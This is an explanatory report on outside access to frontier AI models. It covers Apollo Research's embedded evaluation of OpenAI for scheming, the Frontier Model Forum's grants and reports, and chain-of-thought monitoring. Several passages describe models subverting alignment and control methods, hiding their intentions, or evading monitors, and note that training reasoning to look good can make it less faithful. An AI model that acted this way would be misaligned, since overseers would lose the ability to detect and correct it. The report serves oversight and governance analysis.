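Within three weeks of the announcement, OpenAI and Apollo were publicly disputing the scope of the largest OpenAI pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He added that OpenAI was disappointed by what it saw as an attempt to influence its decision while talks continued. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports both statements.

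The two statements may describe different things, with Meinke referring to the full scope of the assessment and Chen to initial access. OpenAI had announced that Apollo would work in two stages, so access could start narrow and broaden later. Apollo had suggested in July that pilots begin with a small portion of training data. If OpenAI intends to widen access later, its approach resembles that suggestion.

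But a small slice can't support the conclusions OpenAI announced. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims for Apollo to test. "Subversion" here means a model's attempt to undermine the methods developers use to align and control it or its successors.

1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Thorough testing finds no tendency towards it.
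3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The developer would detect reasoning that leads to it.

A single clear case of rewarded subversion would disprove the first claim, but finding none in one part of training wouldn't confirm the claim for the rest. If only one of a run's ten stages encouraged subversion, an evaluator who examined one stage at random would have a 10% chance of picking it. The third claim concerns what models do when staff use them, which can't be determined from training records alone.

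Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, similarly wrote in a memo that the access was insufficient for Apollo to assess the claims. It added that the access was less than OpenAI had announced, which was already less than Altman had promised. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, defended the company's record, telling Axios that it had acted on safety as well as talked about it. Apollo and OpenAI were still negotiating as of 5 December, so the final scope of access could be wider than Meinke feared.

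### Measuring the pilot against Apollo's principles

Even before the dispute, Apollo had said the pilot's terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had set out those standards in several posts that autumn. The table compares Apollo's main requirements with the pilot as OpenAI and Apollo announced it.

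| What Apollo asked for | What the pilot offered |
|---|---|
| Access equivalent to an employee's | Selected models and records, under rules that limit the scope |
| Lasting access | Four months |
| Enough resources | Six evaluators, with tools and computing from OpenAI |
| Specific safety claims to test | Four claims |
| Public reports | Two reports, with possible redactions |

The pilot follows the principles most closely in its design. OpenAI agreed to have specific claims tested, and Apollo Research can publish an unfavourable result. The pilot is weakest on access, the issue over which the December dispute arose. Apollo had said that meaningful testing requires employee-equivalent access, and Transluce says its pilot offers nothing comparable.

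Apollo Research also wanted findings to influence decisions about AI development. This is harder to assess in advance, because a report could reach the board and still have no effect on the next training run. OpenAI could show that it takes the findings seriously by stating beforehand what it would do if Apollo disproved one of the four claims.

OpenAI presented the four agreements as fulfilling a separate set of commitments, the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's promise of 12 September. He welcomes the pilots because OpenAI started them voluntarily and he considers the partners credible. He concludes that the pilots don't provide the employee-level access Altman promised, though they could lead to it.

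### When a company chooses its assessors

OpenAI chose the four organisations, and experts told Reuters that such choices raise doubts about independence. A company can get a comfortable result even from honest evaluators, by picking those whose methods are unlikely to find its particular faults or by no longer inviting those who cause trouble. Each report might then be accurate, but the reports as a whole would give too favourable a picture.

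Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible for people who will handle valuable secrets. But a company could also use them to keep out a persistent critic, and a refusal on security grounds would be hard to contest.

Evaluators depend on companies for resources as well as permission. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on risk assessments, and says these companies have also supplied access and computing credits that it uses for its wider research. Refusing payment does not remove the pressure this dependence creates. A reader who commented on METR's May report argued that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

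Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but readers of its findings should know about the offer. OpenAI's protocols for the four agreements cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could help with ties like this.

The December dispute is some evidence that an assessor can stay independent of the company that chose it. Apollo publicly criticised OpenAI at the start of a four-month project, when Apollo had a lot to lose. But a less established group might have kept quiet, and the criticism didn't get Apollo any more access, which OpenAI still controlled.

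An outside body could assign evaluators to companies and settle disputes about access. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can do part of this job. It is separate from the managers who run the assessments, but it belongs to the board of the foundation linked to the company. A body outside OpenAI would be more convincing, though it would have to know enough about the technology to judge what an evaluator needs. OpenAI argues that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models.

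Even well-protected embedded evaluators would be only a few people from a few organisations. Giving Apollo's evaluators access inside OpenAI doesn't directly help a university researcher with a different question. Transluce says embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public oversight, and it plans to continue its public research and support efforts to widen access for other researchers.

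## What the Frontier Model Forum has done about the two priorities

In their statement of July 2023, the founders listed both problems as priorities but didn't specify whether they were promising money, cooperation with one another or access to their models, or only meant that the problems were important. The Forum's record since then is the best guide. The Forum has helped pay for outside research, though little of it concerns scalable oversight. Its members cooperate on the risks of weapons and cyberattacks, but it has not announced any new access to models for independent researchers.

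### The AI Safety Fund

The founders' first step was to announce a research fund of more than $10 million in October 2023, three months after the launch (Frontier Model Forum, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*). The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts the total at $12 million. The donors were the four founding companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

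| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | April 2024 | December 2025 |
| Recipients | 12 | 11 |
| Total | $4 million | Over $5.2 million |
| Selection | By invitation | From more than 100 proposals |
| Subjects | Biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities, deceptive behaviour | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents, synthetic content |

The two rounds total about $9.2 million, leaving less than $3 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page says the rest is reserved for narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks.

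The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the Fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum has managed the money since then. Applicants in the second round submitted their proposals by January 2025 and received their grants in November, so a project planned for one generation of models might not begin until the next generation was out.

The change of manager also affects the Fund's independence. In its calls for proposals in late 2024, the Fund described itself as independent of its funders and promised that critical views of them wouldn't rule out a grant. There is no sign that the companies steered the second round. But a researcher who plans to criticise OpenAI would now apply to an association whose board includes an OpenAI executive.

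### How much went to scalable oversight

The AI Safety Fund's 2024 request for proposals on AI agents included scalable oversight as one of five topics and referred applicants to the 2022 paper by Bowman and colleagues. The Fund wanted methods that let AI systems provide reliable oversight, ways to strengthen people's ability to oversee AI, and techniques for noticing when an agent leaves safe limits.

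The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the 11 projects it chose across all its second-round calls. Judging by their titles, they fall into these groups:

| Subject | Recipients |
|---|---|
| Oversight of networks of AI agents | Institute for Decentralized AI |
| Monitors that detect scheming by AI agents | Apollo Research |
| How AI agents sanction one another | University of Toronto |
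| Cyberattacks and attacks on safeguards | FAR.AI, Morgan State University, Nemesys Insights, University of Illinois |
| Biology, experiments and large-scale harm | California Institute of Technology, Faculty AI, FutureHouse, SecureBio |

Only one project title mentions oversight. Apollo's work on monitors is a second oversight project if monitoring counts as oversight, and the Toronto study could be a third if the term is defined broadly. The call for proposals on agents capped each budget at $500,000. If the project with oversight in its title was funded under that call, it received less than a tenth of the money in the second round and at most about 5% of the total for both rounds.

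The first round adds little on scalable oversight. Its work on deceptive behaviour is relevant, since a supervisor has to allow for a model that misleads them. But the two completed projects described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* are both biosecurity benchmarks. One has 322 questions about solving problems in virus research, and the other has about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. These benchmarks help a developer decide whether a model is dangerous, but they don't show how to supervise work that nobody can check.

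### Grants for work on released models

The Fund's rules also limited what researchers could study. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* states that grants would go only to projects on deployed versions of state-of-the-art models. In the second round, the call on agents and the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity set the same condition. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity also allowed work on applications and specialised biological design tools.

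The condition makes sense because other groups can repeat an experiment on a released model, and the results concern a system that people use. It also spared Meridian from negotiating with companies for models it didn't control.

But the condition excluded the models that are hardest for outsiders to access. A study like the one on o3's training checkpoints would not have qualified. Nor would a study of a model used only inside a company, even though the companies that owned such models were among the donors.

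The condition applied only to the version of the model, so a company could have let a grantee examine the internals of a released model, but the calls didn't offer this. Grantees could use the money to buy far more API access than the companies' own $1,000 credits allow, or to study the internals of an open-weight model that was good enough to count as frontier. The Fund therefore helped researchers with costs but didn't give them any new permission.

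### The report on third-party assessments

The Forum's main publication on access is its technical report of August 2025 on third-party assessments. It describes three functions that an outside assessment can serve, each of which calls for different material:

| Function | What assessors do | What they may need |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Repeat the developer's tests, review its methods, or check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence | Documents on methods and results, and a nearly identical version of the model to repeat a test |
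| Robustness | Use their own tests or try to break the safeguards | Hands-on use of a representative version, possibly one with limited safety training |
| Supplementation | Help the developer design tests in a specialised field | Enough knowledge of the system, under security and confidentiality controls |

In the report, the Frontier Model Forum concedes that outsiders with their own methods can find risks that a developer's tests can't reveal. A member company would now find it hard to argue that outside testing adds nothing. The Forum also acknowledges that repeating a developer's test is often difficult, because assessors need almost the same model and a full record of the procedure.

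The Forum's main qualification is that outside assessments complement internal safety work but can't replace it. Internal work can't replace outside assessments either. The report blurs this point by saying that open-ended assessments can also involve a company's own staff if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests. Such staff may well catch mistakes, but the public would still have to trust the company.

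The Forum declined to set a standard. It presented the report as a description of members' practices and said that prescribed standards didn't yet exist. It deferred guidelines on what access each kind of assessment needs. But the EU code's safety chapter, published a month earlier, had set more definite terms, including protection for some evaluators who publish their findings. The Forum also planned a follow-up that would relate its three functions to established testing standards, but its list of publications didn't include one as of September 2026.

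The report covers only assessors whom a developer engages. It has nothing for a university group that wants independent research access.

### What the Forum has published on oversight

The Frontier Model Forum has published nothing devoted to scalable oversight. In September 2026, its *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs, five technical reports and one research update. Half of the 24 documents concern biological, nuclear or cyber risks, or the security of AI systems. The Forum's newest release, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, is also about cyber misuse.

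The closest is a three-page brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). It recommends that developers:

- develop and publish tests of how well a supervisor can monitor a model's written reasoning
- generally avoid training the reasoning to "look nice"
- generally prefer designs in which a model has to write out long reasoning
- take these tests into account when they choose training methods and data

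For example, a developer might give up a small gain in capability if it would make the reasoning much harder to read. The Forum stresses that other considerations may override its advice, such as the use of process supervision, in which a supervisor judges the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its answer. This may make the model safer, but training it to write steps that a supervisor rates highly may also make those steps a less accurate record of how it reaches its answers. Anyone designing a scalable oversight method has to weigh that benefit against that risk, and the Forum does not say which should take priority.

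The Forum also notes that monitoring misses harms that don't require complex reasoning, and that advanced models may learn to hide their intentions.

The brief also concerns access, because the Forum declines to recommend that companies publish their models' reasoning. It fears that public attention would push developers to tidy up the reasoning, making it less useful for monitoring. This is a plausible objection to publishing the raw text, but a weaker one to sharing it with a few researchers under a confidentiality agreement. Four members gave METR such access in early 2026.

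*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* argues that developers should give third parties access to their models' reasoning and disclose four indicators, two describing the quality of the reasoning and two measuring how well monitoring works. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four. At least one Forum member, OpenAI, had already begun doing what the Forum's first recommendation asked. Its tests, published in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, found that monitoring a model's reasoning worked far better than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

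### Information that only members receive

Coordination has gone furthest in the exchange of confidential information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, from March 2025, reports that all the members had signed a voluntary agreement covering three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt training data.
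- **Threats**, such as people trying to steal or manipulate a model.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, or a model's ability to act autonomously.

Rival companies need some protection before they exchange such material. A company that tells another how its own safeguards can be defeated risks losing trade secrets, and regulators may suspect collusion when competitors share plans. The Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to define the scope of these exchanges and the legal protections for them.

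By February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity questions that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May, credits the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements" but doesn't describe any, so outsiders can't judge how much it helped.

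The agreement might help with oversight. If a company discovered that its model could evade a monitor, this could count as a flaw that compromises safety, and another company could then check its own monitors. But the Forum's examples mostly concern people attacking or misusing models, so it isn't clear whether members share information about such failures.

The agreement does little for independent researchers because only member companies receive the information, though they may use it for safety research that enables independent evaluations. The Forum plans to include other frontier developers next. It also mentions channels for governments and "relevant stakeholders" but has not said when universities could take part.

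### Public safety and national security

The Forum's stated purpose has changed in a way consistent with this record. The 2023 list had six research areas, most of which could apply to any kind of failure. The Forum now describes itself as "focused on addressing significant risks to public safety and national security". Its annual report gives chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats as examples, and lists four workstreams: AI and biology, AI and cybersecurity, the security of AI systems, and companies' frameworks for managing severe risks.

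Independent research and the science of AI safety remain part of the Forum's mandate. Scalable oversight could also fit the new focus, because a model that escapes supervision could threaten public safety. But no workstream is dedicated to oversight or to access for outside researchers.

The narrower focus has practical advantages. Companies can agree fairly easily that a model shouldn't help someone make a pathogen, and each can benefit from another's warning. The Forum also had operating revenue of only $3 million in its 2025 financial year, so it could hardly run its own large research programme on top of its other work.

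### What members did outside the Forum

Forum members worked on scalable oversight individually, without a Forum programme. OpenAI ran the first weak-to-strong experiments, researchers at Anthropic led the first sandwiching test, and Google DeepMind trained a model through debate. Each company could do this without asking its rivals, and the others could build on the published results.

Members have also helped fund a larger programme, the Alignment Project, run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It began in July 2025 with over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic backed it from the start, and Microsoft and OpenAI joined later. OpenAI's contribution of £5.6 million is larger than the AI Safety Fund's whole second round.

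The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and chose 60 projects after review by outside experts and a moderation board. Alignment is a broader subject than scalable oversight, but some of the work is closely related. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. As in debate, this relies on one AI system to expose another's mistakes, but LawZero also trains the checker to have as little agency as possible.

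The Alignment Project shows that several Forum members were willing to pay for research on problems like scalable oversight. They gave the money to an institute that has its own research staff, and this arrangement leaves donors less involved in choosing projects than they are now at the Fund. However, a grant from the institute doesn't by itself give a researcher access to a donor's unreleased models.

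OpenAI and Anthropic went further on access in 2025, when they tested each other's models. Two companies can arrange such an exchange faster than six can, but it gives access only to a competitor's employees, and university researchers learn only what the companies decide to publish.

### Whether self-set priorities bind anyone

Critics of self-regulation can point out that nothing happens to a company that ignores a priority it set for itself. The founders gave no deadline or budget for the six research areas, so nobody can show that they missed a target. In *Wrapping up 2025*, the Future of Life Institute concluded that companies' safety practices still fell short of emerging global standards despite their public commitments. It also found that none of the companies it reviewed had presented an explicit plan for controlling or aligning AI systems smarter than people, which is the problem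 scalable oversight is meant to help solve.

Voluntary statements have multiplied. In autumn 2026, the White House and leading AI companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the commitment a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions about governance unanswered. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that signed ten principles for responsible development in December. The companies may sincerely intend to follow each new statement, but signing one is much easier than carrying out the previous one.

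The 2023 list is hard to enforce partly because it is voluntary and partly because it specifies no amounts. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project was also voluntary, but anyone can check the amount. The list would have been easier to enforce, at least through public criticism, if it had included a specific sum for oversight research or a specific number of places for outside researchers.

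### What only an industry body can do

The Forum defends its role by arguing that some safety work requires competitors to cooperate, and that they will do so only through a body they trust. In its May 2026 brief, it argues that companies share less if they fear that their disclosures will help a rival or lead to a penalty or a lawsuit. A narrow agreement with legal safeguards can overcome this fear. A university can't arrange such an exchange, and a regulator that collects the same information may make companies more guarded.

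The argument is convincing for warnings about attacks. It also suggests that the Forum could do more about access than about oversight, since members can already do oversight research alone. The six members could agree on a standard contract, a shared safe harbour, or a minimum period for testing, instead of leaving outside researchers to negotiate with each company separately. Each company might then worry less that outside scrutiny would put it at a disadvantage, because its rivals would face the same scrutiny. The Forum has done none of this, although it has got the same companies to sign a much more sensitive agreement.

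Some members now want a body with a stronger role. By July 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulation. They agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but differed on the government's role (Constantin, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, 2026). In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two companies on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

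*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), citing a report by The Information, says the companies hoped to launch the authority by early 2027. It would be modelled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The plan therefore lacks an important part of the FINRA model, which is accountability to a government agency. Bill Gates said that month that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

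The authority could set a standard for outside assessment, which the Forum declined to do in its 2025 report. But its enforcement powers were still undecided in September, and certification would mainly help auditors whom companies hire. Independent researchers would benefit only if the standard also required companies to give access to people they hadn't chosen.
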